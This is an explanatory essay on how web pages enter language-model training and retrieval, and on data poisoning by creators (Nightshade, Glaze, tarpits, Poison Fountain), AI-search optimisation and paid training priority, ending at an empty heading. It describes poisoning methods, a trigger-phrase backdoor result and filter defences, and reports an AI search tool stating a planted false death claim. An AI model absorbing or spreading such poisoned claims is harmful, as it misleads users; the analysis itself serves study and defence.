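# Data Poisoning by Content Creators and Paid Priority in Language Model Training

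## How a web page becomes part of a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Companies build these models, including the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by running a learning procedure over trillions of words, a large share of them from public web pages. People who write web pages can therefore try to influence what the models learn. Some artists, writers and site owners spoil the text that AI companies collect, in protest or self-defence. Some firms write pages hoping that models will learn from them. Some commentators expect that brands and authors will soon pay AI companies to include their text in training or give it extra weight, an arrangement called *paid priority* here.

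For published text to influence a language model through training, it has to reach the training data and change the model, and that change has to survive later training. A chatbot with live web search can also retrieve a page without being trained on it, and this route may matter more.

The leading companies disclose little about how they choose and process training text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, is one of the fullest public accounts of a recent pipeline. It describes a family of models and their training data (a collection called Dolma 3), code and intermediate versions. This section follows an invented web page through that pipeline. In March 2024, Brackwater Stoves, a small maker of camping stoves, publishes a 900-word review on its website comparing its new stove with two rivals.

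### From the page to the training corpus

A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, must first fetch the review. Most of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes snapshots of the web. The Olmo team got 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots, dating from mid-2013 to the end of 2024. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to skip certain pages, and some also limit automated traffic or forbid it in their terms of use. If Brackwater's web host blocks crawlers, the review won't reach the model this way.

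Software then extracts the readable text and removes menus, footers and page code. The text it can extract depends on how the crawler saves the page. Common Crawl stores a page as the server sends it, before any scripts run. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that automatically placed advertisements are missing from these copies because scripts load them later. A banner that Brackwater buys on a camping site therefore adds no text to the stored page. Readers' comments usually are in the stored page, so a stranger's comment under the review may be extracted along with it.

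Ettinger and colleagues then filtered the pool. They dropped addresses on lists of spam and adult sites, then documents that were very short or very long, then those with too many symbols, too few letters or a lot of internal repetition. The length rule alone removed 103.4 billion documents, about 40 percent of the pool. Another rule deleted lines with stock phrases such as "items in cart", which may be common on a shop's website. A language classifier kept only documents that it rated at least 65 percent likely to be English. About 38.7 billion documents remained, some 15 percent of the original pool. A 900-word review in ordinary prose should pass these filters, but a product page with a photograph, a price and two lines of description probably would not.

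Many of the remaining documents were copies, since the same page appears in many snapshots and the same text on many sites. Removing exact copies cut the corpus from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. The team then looked for near-copies by dividing the number of short word sequences that two documents shared by the number found in either, aiming to catch pairs that scored 0.80 or more. They kept the most recently crawled version, which left 9.8 billion documents. Finally, they cut passages of 500 bytes or longer that recurred across the corpus. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports a similar drop in another corpus built from Common Crawl, where removing exact copies reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

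Brackwater therefore gains nothing by posting identical copies of a review on fifty partner sites. Fifty lightly altered versions might do a little better, because the Olmo team split the corpus into 32 parts and searched for near-copies only within each part.

Two more classifiers then sorted the remaining documents. One assigned each document to one of 24 topics. It matched the reference labels for about 76 percent of a test sample, so a stove review could well be assigned the wrong topic. The other gave each document a quality score. It was trained with question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations as examples of good text, and text from a general web corpus as examples of bad text. The score therefore measures something like resemblance to a helpful answer, not whether the text is true. A review that raises a buyer's question and answers it plainly, even if the boiling times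 it gave were wrong, would probably outrank one made of slogans.

### Mixing and upweighting

The developer now decides how much of each kind of text the model will train on. To choose the blend of topics, Ettinger and colleagues trained and tested many tiny models, each on a different blend. They used the results to fit a statistical model that predicts test performance from the blend, then picked the blend with the best predicted performance. That blend strongly favoured science, mathematics and software, which left a smaller share for pages on other topics, such as camping stoves.

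Within each topic they let better-scoring documents appear more often. This is *upweighting*: making a source count for more in training, usually by showing it to the model more than once. Suppose a topic holds $X$ tokens (words or word fragments) and the final mix calls for $Z$. Let $f(q)$ be the number of times that a document at quality rank $q$ appears, where $q$ runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The team looked for a rising curve that satisfies

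$$\int_0^1 f(q)\,dq = \frac{Z}{X}, \qquad 0 \le f(q) \le 7.$$

The limit of seven copies per document came from experiments. In one example curve, the bottom 40 percent of documents are removed and the top 5 percent appear seven times. To use hypothetical numbers, if a topic has 100 billion tokens and the training mix needs 120 billion, the top 5 percent supplies 35 billion, or 29 percent of the training data on that topic. Depending on its score, Brackwater's review could be left out of training or included seven times.

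Developers treat whole sources the same way. A set of mathematical web pages grew from 34 billion tokens in Olmo's pool to 152 billion in its mix, while Wikipedia shrank from 3.7 billion to 2.5 billion. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes source weights and extra repetition meant to increase a model's exposure to high-value data. In each case the developer sets the weights, at present to make better models. Paid priority would need a different reason for choosing the weights, but no new mechanism at this step.

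The finished mix came to 5.93 trillion tokens, 76 percent of them from Common Crawl. It contains 3.15 billion web documents, compared with 9.67 billion in the cleaned pool. These totals don't give a single page's chance of inclusion, because the original 252.6 billion documents included many repeat visits to the same pages, but Graf and colleagues have estimated the odds directly for text planted in comments.

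### From corpus to chatbot

In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the training program feeds this text to the model, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It does this by reducing the loss $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The review leaves a small change in the weights, mixed with the changes from everything else, rather than a file that the model can later open.

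A 900-word review is about 1,200 tokens. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 4.2 million tokens per adjustment, over roughly 1.4 million adjustments. Each time the review appears in training, it makes up about one part in 3,500 of the tokens used for a single adjustment.

The model then went through a shorter stage called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of more selectively chosen material. Less than a quarter came from the best-scoring Common Crawl pages. Much of the rest was synthetic, written or rewritten by other models. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and another model to write questions about Wikipedia passages. If a developer turned the stove review into questions like these, Brackwater's sentences would be lost, but one of their claims might remain as the answer to a question about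 which stove boils a litre fastest.

Midtraining gave the developer a second way to favour a source. Ettinger and colleagues saved small but valuable sources for this stage because they might have little effect among six trillion tokens. They also ran their own crawl of scientific, educational and general sites, starting from hand-made lists of websites they considered valuable, and used only the top 2.83 percent of what it collected. The listed websites therefore had a way into the model that Brackwater's website did not.

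After a further stage that taught the model to handle long documents came *post-training*, the steps that turn a text predictor into an assistant. For the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, there were three:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. The team used about 2.15 million requests, with other AI models supplying many of the answers.
- **Preference optimization** trains it on pairs of answers, one marked better than the other. The team used a common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Many pairs set a reply from a large model against one from a much smaller model.
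- **Reinforcement learning** has the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. Programs checked the mathematics, the code and whether answers followed instructions, while another AI model graded open-ended chat.

Brackwater's web page cannot enter these stages directly. An opinion about Brackwater's stoves could still enter indirectly if the models that wrote the example answers had learned it from the web. Post-training can also change what a model recommends, so it may alter or remove a preference learned in pretraining.

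It is unclear how far this describes the products most people use. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline with the same main steps (extraction, language and quality filters, removal of near-copies), which suggests that they are common practice. But Graf and colleagues caution that crawlers at the major AI companies may differ in what they visit, how often, and what they filter out. Those companies don't publish their training corpora or how heavily they weight each source, and outsiders cannot check whether a particular page was used in training.

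### Two routes to an answer

Suppose a camper asks a chatbot which small stove to buy. Brackwater's review can affect the answer through the model's weights, as just described, or through *retrieval*, in which the chatbot fetches web pages and reads them before replying.

In retrieval, the model writes a search query, a search tool returns results, and the model opens one or more of them. The page text is then added to the model's input along with the question, and the weights don't change. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Instruct to do this with about 6,600 recorded sessions in which another model answered questions using Google search and a tool for opening pages.

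A new web page can reach a chatbot much faster through search than through training. Olmo 3's Common Crawl text stops at the end of December 2024, and the paper describing the models came out in December 2025. The largest model took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation, so computing explains little of the gap. *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, published in April 2026, reports using web snapshots up to October 2025, a lag of about six months. A search engine can list a new page within hours, and a chatbot that uses the engine can read the page as soon as it is listed.

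If Brackwater later corrects its review, the next chatbot that opens the page reads the correction, but a finished model keeps what it learned from the old version until the developer retrains or replaces it. A chatbot can show a link to a page it retrieved, but no label shows when a page in the training data has influenced an answer, which can happen even when the chatbot doesn't search. A small model may retain very little about obscure facts, though. On a sample of short factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct answered 3.3 percent correctly from its weights alone and 79.2 percent with search and browsing. Larger models retain more facts, so this gap can't be assumed to be typical of the leading chatbots.

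### Four ways to influence what a model says

*Data poisoning* means placing text in training data to change or damage the resulting model against its developer's wishes. Graf and colleagues distinguish two aims. An attacker may want to reach the model's users by getting it to repeat a claim or recommend a product, or may target the model itself, for example by planting text that teaches it to answer certain phrases with nonsense. Brackwater would be poisoning data if it used a bot to post invented test results under thousands of camping articles. So would a novelist who fed garbled chapters to crawlers, though for different reasons.

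*Legitimate persuasion* is accurate text written partly so that models will learn it. For example, Brackwater measures its boiling times honestly, publishes them in clear prose and hopes that they end up in a model's weights. *Optimization for AI search* targets retrieval instead of training, and the firm arranges its page so that chatbots will find, quote and link to it. *Paid priority* means paying a developer to include or upweight chosen content in training. No sale of this kind is publicly documented.

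Three questions separate these practices.

| Practice | Is the text true? | Does the developer consent? | Does the developer receive money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Often not, but it can be | No | No |
| Legitimate persuasion | Yes | Tacitly, by collecting public text of this kind | No |
| Optimization for AI search | It varies | To some techniques and not others | No |
| Paid priority | It varies | Yes, by agreement | Yes |

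If a bot posted accurate boiling times under ten thousand articles, that would still count as poisoning, because the developer would object to the method. A filter cannot always detect poisoning from the text alone. The planted texts that Graf and colleagues tested included short, fluent claims that one car brand suits rough roads better than another, which a satisfied driver might have written in good faith. The developer agrees to paid priority, but the text may still be false, and the person asking about stoves is not a party to the deal. Paid priority also differs from licensing, in which AI companies pay publishers for text.

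## The case for creators spoiling the data taken from them

Most creators who spoil their published work object first to the lack of consent. AI companies copied pictures and writing from the web without asking or paying, and built products that now compete with those creators. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a tool for poisoning images, gives one of the fullest versions of the argument. It argues that lawsuits and regulation move slowly, and that in the meantime owners can only make requests, through opt-out lists or robots.txt. A developer can ignore a request without penalty, and the owner has no reliable way to find out.

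Poisoning would make ignoring the request more expensive. The Nightshade team said it wanted to make unlicensed data expensive enough that licensing pictures from their creators became a realistic alternative, and denied wanting to break models (MediaNama, 2024). A developer that might be collecting spoiled pictures has to inspect everything it takes, or buy from someone who will vouch for the files. Axios, in *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023), described Nightshade as a way to penalize developers without a lawsuit.

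Site owners also lose traffic and revenue when AI tools take their content without sending readers back, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Crawlers Are Reshaping The Web, Threatening Quality Of Online Information* (2026). Crawlers can slow a small site or knock it offline.

Much of this case rests on the factual claims that crawlers ignore creators' requests and that creators can do little else to keep them out.

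### What artists can control

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested both claims in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. They surveyed 203 artists, examined 1,182 artists' websites and recorded how crawlers behaved on sites of their own. Two of the team, Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao, also worked on Nightshade, and the team recruited respondents through artists' social and professional networks. The survey therefore probably over-represents people who were already worried about AI, though this doesn't affect the website and crawler measurements.

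In the survey, 79 percent of respondents expected AI art to have at least a moderate effect on their job security. Some 83 percent had already taken action, and 71 percent of those had used Glaze, a tool that alters pictures to make an artist's style harder to copy. More than 97 percent wanted a way to block AI crawlers, yet 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three-quarters of that group said they would probably use it, although 77 percent doubted that AI companies would respect it.

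Some artists who know about robots.txt still can't use it. Thirty-eight of the artists had their own websites and knew about the file before the survey. Of these, 27 had never used it, most often because they didn't know how, and nine had no control over it.

Whether an artist's website blocks AI crawlers seems to depend more on the host's default setting than on what the artist says they want. Over 78 percent of the websites ran on one of eight hosting services. Only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt directly, and no artist in the sample had done so. Squarespace has a simple switch that adds ten AI crawlers to the file, but only 49 of its 293 artists had turned it on. Carbonmade blocks two AI crawlers by default, so all of its artists were covered without having to do anything.

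Liu and colleagues ran two websites for six months from September 2024, both with robots.txt files that told AI crawlers to stay out. Nine AI crawlers visited. Seven obeyed, including Common Crawl's crawler and the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and crawled the site anyway. The ninth, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users, visited once without checking the file, though it obeyed in a separate test. Crawlers for smaller services complied much less often. Of 23 crawlers run by outside companies for apps in ChatGPT's store, 20 never checked robots.txt, and only one reliably followed it.

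So the claim that AI companies ignore robots.txt is too strong for the biggest companies' training crawlers that identify themselves. A crawler posing as an ordinary browser would not appear in these counts. But robots.txt still gives artists only limited protection. The file covers only the artist's own site, so copies that other people post elsewhere are unprotected. A rule added today doesn't affect pages that Common Crawl saved ten years ago. And Google and Apple use the same crawlers for search and AI training, so a site that wants to stay in search results has to trust them to honour a special "no training" entry in robots.txt.

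A site can also refuse to send pages to crawlers it recognizes. Liu and colleagues found that at least 14 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites did this to two Anthropic crawlers. Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, offers such blocking as a single switch. The switch stopped 17 AI crawlers when the team tested it. The team could determine the setting for 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites, and only 107 of them had it on. Blocking is more dependable than a request, but when one crawler collects pages for both search and training, a site can't block one use without blocking the other.

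The study also contains some evidence that refusing access helps in a negotiation. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites dropped their robots.txt rules against OpenAI's training crawler, and many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. The refusals may not have caused the deals. An illustrator with one Squarespace page has much less to trade than a publisher with dozens of domains, and advocates of poisoning hope to give the illustrator some of the publisher's leverage.

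### Wasting a crawler's time

The mildest tools try to waste crawlers' time and computing power rather than damage the model. Cloudflare launched one, AI Labyrinth, in March 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), blocking a crawler alerts its operator, who then changes tactics. When Labyrinth is on, Cloudflare instead gives suspected scrapers hidden links to a long series of AI-written pages. The scraper wastes time on material unrelated to the site. Following the links also identifies it as a bot, since no person would go four links deep into these pages, and Cloudflare can then add it to a list of known bots.

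Cloudflare filled Labyrinth's pages with real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. Labyrinth is therefore hardly poison, since any pages that reached a training corpus would add dull but accurate text.

Tarpits are a rougher method. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes a developer, Aaron, who noticed that Facebook's crawler had hit his site more than 30 million times. He wrote Nepenthes, which he calls aggressive malware, to give robots.txt some "teeth". It sends crawlers into an endless maze of files and can also feed them "Markov babble", which looks like language at a glance but means nothing. A program generates this text by choosing each word based on which words tend to follow the last few.

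These tools probably waste some of a crawler's resources by making it request useless pages, but it's unclear how much. Cloudflare counted more than 50 billion AI crawler requests a day on its network, but its announcement doesn't include how many Labyrinth absorbed or what they cost anyone. It also gives no measurement to support the claim that the maze significantly reduces the useful training text a crawler can gather. The site or its host also has to serve all those pages. Schneier (2025), in *AI Data Poisoning*, expected an arms race in which scrapers become stealthier and better at filtering, traps become more convincing, and both sides waste a lot of energy.

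### Making one's own work unusable

The University of Chicago group that later made Nightshade released Glaze in 2023 to make illustrators' styles harder to imitate. An imitator can train an existing image model a little further on 10 or 20 of an illustrator's pictures. Glaze makes small changes to each picture so that the model learns the wrong style. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, found that imitation became much less successful, and that artists would accept fairly large changes to their work in return for this protection.

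*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested whether people could get around Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Simple methods defeated all three, and the paper warns that such tools give artists a false sense of security. An imitator can also keep the file and wait for a better method, since the artist protects a picture only once, when posting it.

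Writers don't really have an equivalent. An artist can alter an image in ways viewers barely notice, but readers see any change to the words of a paragraph. Tools for text therefore mostly leave the real page unchanged and put decoys beside it. The decoys may hinder a crawler, but they don't make the original any less useful for training. A novelist who wants to keep a chapter out of a model's training data still has to rely on robots.txt, block crawlers, or avoid publishing it openly.

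### Damaging the model itself

Nightshade goes further than Glaze because its damage reaches everyone who uses the model. It relies on what Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. An image model may learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but only a tiny share of them show any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public set of 600 million pictures, the word "dragon" appears in 0.049 percent of captions. Someone who wants to spoil "dragon" has to outweigh only those pictures and pictures of closely related things.

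A Nightshade picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person and has "dog" in its caption, but to the model its features resemble those of something else, perhaps a cat. A model trained on enough of these pictures draws cats when users ask for dogs. Shan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open image model at the time, further on 50,000 ordinary pictures plus some poisoned ones. An automatic classifier judged the attack successful 85 percent of the time with 100 poisoned pictures and 96 percent of the time with 200. The attack also affected related words, so a user could not avoid it by asking for a "puppy". In another model, the attack still worked 84 percent of the time after further training on 200,000 clean pictures.

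These results are strong, but the conditions helped. In one of the smaller models, success took a number of poisoned pictures equal to about 2 percent of the clean pictures related to the concept:

$$N_{\text{poison}} \approx 0.02 \times N_{\text{clean}}$$

In LAION-Aesthetic, 92 percent of concepts have at most 1.2 million pictures each, counting those of closely related concepts. If the 2 percent ratio held at that scale, spoiling a concept with 1.2 million pictures in a model trained from scratch would take 24,000 poisoned pictures. A lone artist could not supply that many, but a film studio or a large coordinated group might.

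Shan and colleagues also showed that attacking many concepts at once can wreck a model's ability to generate images of any kind. When they poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, a score for how well the model's images matched their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, where random noise scores 0.20. If the team combined these 25,000 poisoned images with its standard update of 50,000 clean ones, a third of the training data was poisoned.

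In earlier tests, several defences did little against Nightshade, including discarding pictures whose captions seemed not to match and having software rewrite every caption. Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, found one that worked. They used the protection tools to produce many poisoned examples and trained a detector on them. It caught 99.98 percent of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones, and could then strip out the poison. Hanna Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used for training without consent. The team presented the result as a call for better tools. By then, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025), people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times.

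Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, targets language models. Futurism, drawing on a report in The Register, wrote that site owners hide links on their pages that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. An unnamed source told The Register that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies. On their website, they say they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems."

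That grievance differs from the artists', and it changes the bargaining argument. Raising the cost of unlicensed data gives creators leverage only if companies can avoid the poison by paying. A user called atomic128 posted the project to the technology forum Hacker News. In the thread, *Poison Fountain* (2026), one commenter compared it to copy protection, with clean data for companies that pay and poison for those that steal. Another replied that the project's site doesn't read like that at all. Its makers don't appear to be selling anything.

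There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has damaged a model, but its bugs can be subtle. A sample that someone pasted into the thread gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres, about a thousand too many, and subtracts a satellite's altitude instead of adding it. A filter that looks for gibberish might well miss these errors. Supporters of poisoning often cite an experiment in which 250 documents compromised models of different sizes, but those documents made the models produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase, a much narrower effect than making them worse at programming.

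The most visible success so far came from a group with no special tools. By August 2026, a Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Its members had been posting that Vice President JD Vance died of rabies. In June, DuckDuckGo's AI search results stated that Vance had passed the disease to President Trump and that both were dead. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blamed partly the campaign and partly the AI's tendency to invent connections between sources. The falsehood reached people through live search, so the incident is little evidence of whether such posts can change a model in training.

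### Objections and replies

Critics most often say that filters will catch the poison. One commenter on Hacker News wrote that large developers have big, well-funded data-quality divisions and test which new data improves a model most. A public poisoning tool also gives developers samples to study, as Nightshade did for Foerster and colleagues. Poison Fountain's text changes each time, which defeats simple pattern matching, but statistical tests or another model might still recognize it. A developer that has a model rewrite web pages before training would also remove much of the nonsense.

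Shan and colleagues argue that if developers detect Nightshade pictures and throw them away, the poison has worked as a "do-not-train" label. This is a good answer for artists who only want to be left out of training. LightShed weakens this argument, because a developer that can clean a picture has no reason to throw it away. The argument also doesn't help much with text, since a developer can discard a site's decoy pages and keep the real ones.

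Others argue that poisoning raises developers' costs. "Any rat who rejects all poisons without error would surely starve," wrote one Hacker News commenter, meaning that a filter strict enough to stop every bad page would also discard too many good ones. But developers have a lot of text to spare. Ettinger and colleagues discarded about 85 percent of their documents before looking for duplicates, and still had trillions of words to train on. For this argument to work, poisoning would have to add noticeably to the cost of the filtering developers already do, and there seems to be no published estimate of how much it adds.

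If filtering works mainly for those who can afford it, poisoning hurts the wrong people. Google or OpenAI may hardly notice, while a university group or a small open-source project trains on whatever it can get. One commenter worried that this would cement the existing oligopoly. A defender could reply that the damage depends on where the poison is placed. A trap that catches only crawlers that break robots.txt rules spares anyone who follows the rules, whatever their budget. I find this persuasive for tarpits set up that way, but the evidence from Liu and colleagues suggests they would mostly miss the big companies whose money the artists want.

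Traps can also catch crawlers unconnected to AI companies. As Tori Noble argues in Techdirt, journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive depend on automated access to the web too.

A successful campaign would also harm people who use the model. An opinion piece in TechRadar accepts that artists have a real grievance, but objects that AI already gets facts wrong and poisoning adds to the problem. On Hacker News, someone asked what happens if a person takes medical advice from a poisoned model and dies. One commenter replied that people shouldn't rely on these models for such things, and another wanted people to lose trust in them as soon as possible. Both replies are harsh on someone who copies a faulty calculation from a chatbot and never hears of the protest. The objection is much weaker against Glaze, which interferes only with copying an artist's style, or against Labyrinth, whose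 pages are true.

Three researchers at Monash University, writing in Stuff (2026), ask whether poisoning could count as civil disobedience. They say it may break computer misuse laws in the United States or Britain, but they cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought illegal protest can help stabilize a constitutional system. They argue that poisoning may be justified where the state lets AI companies violate people's rights, and compare it to older forms of workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. They concede that because people trust AI too much, poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

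The sugar bowls show the difficulty, since the guests get the salt. Rawls also required civil disobedience to be public and those who took part to accept the legal consequences. A site owner who openly warns crawlers about a trap comes closer to this than an anonymous group hiding bugs in code. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems, but doubts that doing so amounts to resistance against the exploitation of creative work.

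Propagandists can use the same methods. The blog post *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* speculates that one fake news site exists to get language models to absorb its China-friendly articles. Liu and colleagues found 79 sites that explicitly invited OpenAI's training crawler. Some were popular right-wing misinformation sites, which the researchers thought might want to spread their claims to language models.

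Thomson, a scholar of visual communication, and colleagues see poisoning as a response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users. Defenders can also point to a real difference between an artist who uses Nightshade, who would be happy for developers to leave the picture alone, and a propagandist, who needs them to use the material. By that test, the Reddit users who spread the rabies story acted more like propagandists than like artists protecting their work, because their joke only worked if an AI system picked it up.

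## Who should pay whom for training on a text

Artists who poison their pictures want AI companies to leave the work alone or pay for it. Some writers, by contrast, think being in a model's training data is worth so much to an author that charging for it makes little sense, and a few say they would pay to be included. Their critics reply that AI companies built enormously valuable products from writing they took without paying, so any money should go to the writers. Much of the disagreement is about how much a single text is worth to an AI company and how much being included is worth to the author.

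### Writers who would pay

In *You Should Write More Online* (2024), Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist known for long posts on language models, wrote, "I would, in fact, pay money to ensure Gwern.net is in training corpuses." He wants future models to suit his own projects better, so he posts heavily documented code. He also thinks that people who stop publishing erase their values and preferences from later models, and that text written now may matter most because future models will learn partly from what earlier ones produced. He thinks so many people are going quiet because the risks of writing in public are immediate and the benefits come later.

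Charging for training on a text can limit its influence on models. Gwern, in *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, advises authors to make their text easy to scrape by not requiring a login or forbidding AI crawlers. He considers Reddit an increasingly doubtful place to publish because only a few big companies can afford its licensing fees, which keeps its text out of everyone else's training data. He also recommends nonfiction because he suspects that models learn to treat claims in a novel as true only inside the novel. He cites as evidence that developers often repeat nonfiction sources such as Wikipedia many times in training. However, the Olmo 3 team cut back on Wikipedia. Gwern calls his advice speculation, and most of it is untested.

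The economist Tyler Cowen would like to be remembered. *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading*, a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a New Yorker article about his decision to start "writing for the AIs". Cowen observed that the world eventually forgets almost every famous writer. A model with enough of someone's text might learn how that person thinks, so descendants or fans could question the model instead of reading old books. He began posting about unremarkable parts of his childhood so that a future AI could write a good biography of him. He doesn't have to pay anyone to do this, since he can publish the posts on his blog for free.

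Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, turned these hopes into a prediction about money. He wrote The Technium's *Paying AIs to Read My Books* after Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over some 500,000 pirated books. Authors who expect AI companies to pay them "have it backwards", he wrote. Soon authors and their publishers will pay the companies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

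1. People increasingly accept what AI systems tell them. Kelly long ago stopped questioning calculators, then Google, and now finds most answers from current AIs reliable.
2. Those answers reflect the text that developers used for training.
3. People also rely on AIs to find and suggest things, so work that the AIs don't know is as good as nonexistent.
4. An author who wants influence should therefore want to be in the training data, and it will be worth paying for.

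Research by the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, gives the first premise some support. Only a third of users said they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28 percent said they rarely or never do. People who don't check an answer may still doubt it, but they will find it hard to notice when it relies on one author's opinions.

Scott Alexander disputes the second premise in *Writing For The AIs*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagines publishing a good argument for atheism. He argues that AI companies will train their models to be neutral about religion because the subject is too sensitive to leave to whatever is on the web. If they didn't, and a model averaged everything it had read, his essay would have almost no effect amid so much religious writing. A model clever enough to work through the question itself wouldn't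 need the essay. For one essay to matter, a model would have to be discerning enough to pick it out from millions of Reddit comments, but not capable enough to do without it. Alexander doesn't see what theory of AI motivation would produce that.

This objection is strong for an essay about God but much weaker for a review of camping stoves. A developer has an obvious reason to train a model to be neutral about religion, but hardly any reason to make it neutral about Brackwater's boiling times. There is also much less other text about stoves than about God.

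Kelly's third premise does not distinguish between learning about a book in training and finding it through search. A chatbot that searches the web can find a book that was never in its training data and describe it from the publisher's page or a review. The premise holds only if search fails, or if the model must already know enough about the book to think of looking for it. The second condition is plausible for an idea that nobody would think to search for by name.

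Even if inclusion is valuable, authors needn't buy what developers already take for free. Four of the five books that Kelly published in New York were in the pirated library. Anthropic says it didn't use that library to train its released models, but Kelly assumes that it and its rivals used something similar. He also points out that AIs haven't been trained on millions of other books, because their copyright status is unclear or inconvenient, or because they are in less widely used languages. An author who owns the rights to one of those books could allow training on it for free. Paying makes sense when permission isn't enough, perhaps because a developer limits how many books it takes, or because the author wants more weight than other authors get. But extra weight helps only while rivals don't have it. If every author of gardening books bought double weight, none would gain an advantage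 over the others.

Kelly is more cautious about whether he would pay than about whether others would. He says he "might even be willing to pay", or would at least do what he could to help AIs take in his work. He would like his books to be AI's textbooks, and asks, "What author would not?"

Alexander is one such author. He once met a well-connected man who was assembling great works of literature and ethics to train an AI on. The man offered to include books of Alexander's choice for free and give them extra weight. Alexander believed he could do it, but couldn't name a book. He dislikes AI imitations of his style, and he is uneasy about a dead writer's tastes shaping the lives of people centuries from now. But he likes the idea of being useful. When GPT answers a question by sending him to one of his own old posts, he hopes it will do the same for the next thousand people. He expects his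 posts to be useful in this way for only a few years, until AIs can review the evidence as well as he can.

Jonathan Corbet, a veteran writer on the Linux operating system, quoted Kelly's prediction and said this sort of thing makes him want "a different world to live in".

### What developers might owe

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, tried to put a figure on the debt. They asked what it would cost to hire people to write a model's training data from scratch. To keep the estimate low, they assumed that workers write 30 words a minute without stopping to think, research or edit, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The cost of a text is then

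$$\text{cost in dollars} = \frac{\text{number of words}}{30 \times 60} \times 3.85$$

A 70,000-word novel comes to $150, and Brackwater's 900-word review comes to $1.93. The whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* comes to about $86,000, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing.

Kandpal and Raffel compared these figures with the cost of training 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, counting hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. For every model, the data would have cost at least ten times as much as the training, though usually no more than 1,000 times as much. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train. They also looked at ten organizations that had recently trained large models. For eight of them, the data would have cost more than a tenth of a year's revenue, and for three, more than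 all of it.

The calculation is simple and its inputs are low, so it is good evidence that these models depend on a vast amount of unpaid work. It is weaker evidence of what developers owe. Developers don't need to commission the text again, because it already exists and copying it costs very little. Many of its writers already got what they wanted from it, such as a salary, customers or the satisfaction of winning an argument. The method also ignores quality, so spam counts as much as medical advice of the same length.

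It also produces a small sum for each writer. The novelist's $150 is a twentieth of the roughly $3,000 a book in the Anthropic settlement, half of which goes to publishers. As Kelly explains, Anthropic was liable for keeping pirated copies, not for training, which the judge treated as lawful when the books were properly obtained. Dan Cohen, who writes the newsletter *Humane Ingenuity*, suggests that the settlement may suit Anthropic as well as the authors, because the industry spends much more on chips, data centres and star employees.

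Kandpal and Raffel raise two objections to their own position. The first is that a software engineer who reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, speeds up the company's product and gets a raise doesn't owe the blogger a share, so perhaps a model developer doesn't either. The second is that if the law required payment for everything, only the richest companies could afford to train large models, which would entrench the firms that creators most want to restrain. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties as a way around the second problem, since a small developer could pay out of later income. But most web pages don't record who wrote them or where to send payment in a form that software can read.

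### Licences and tolls

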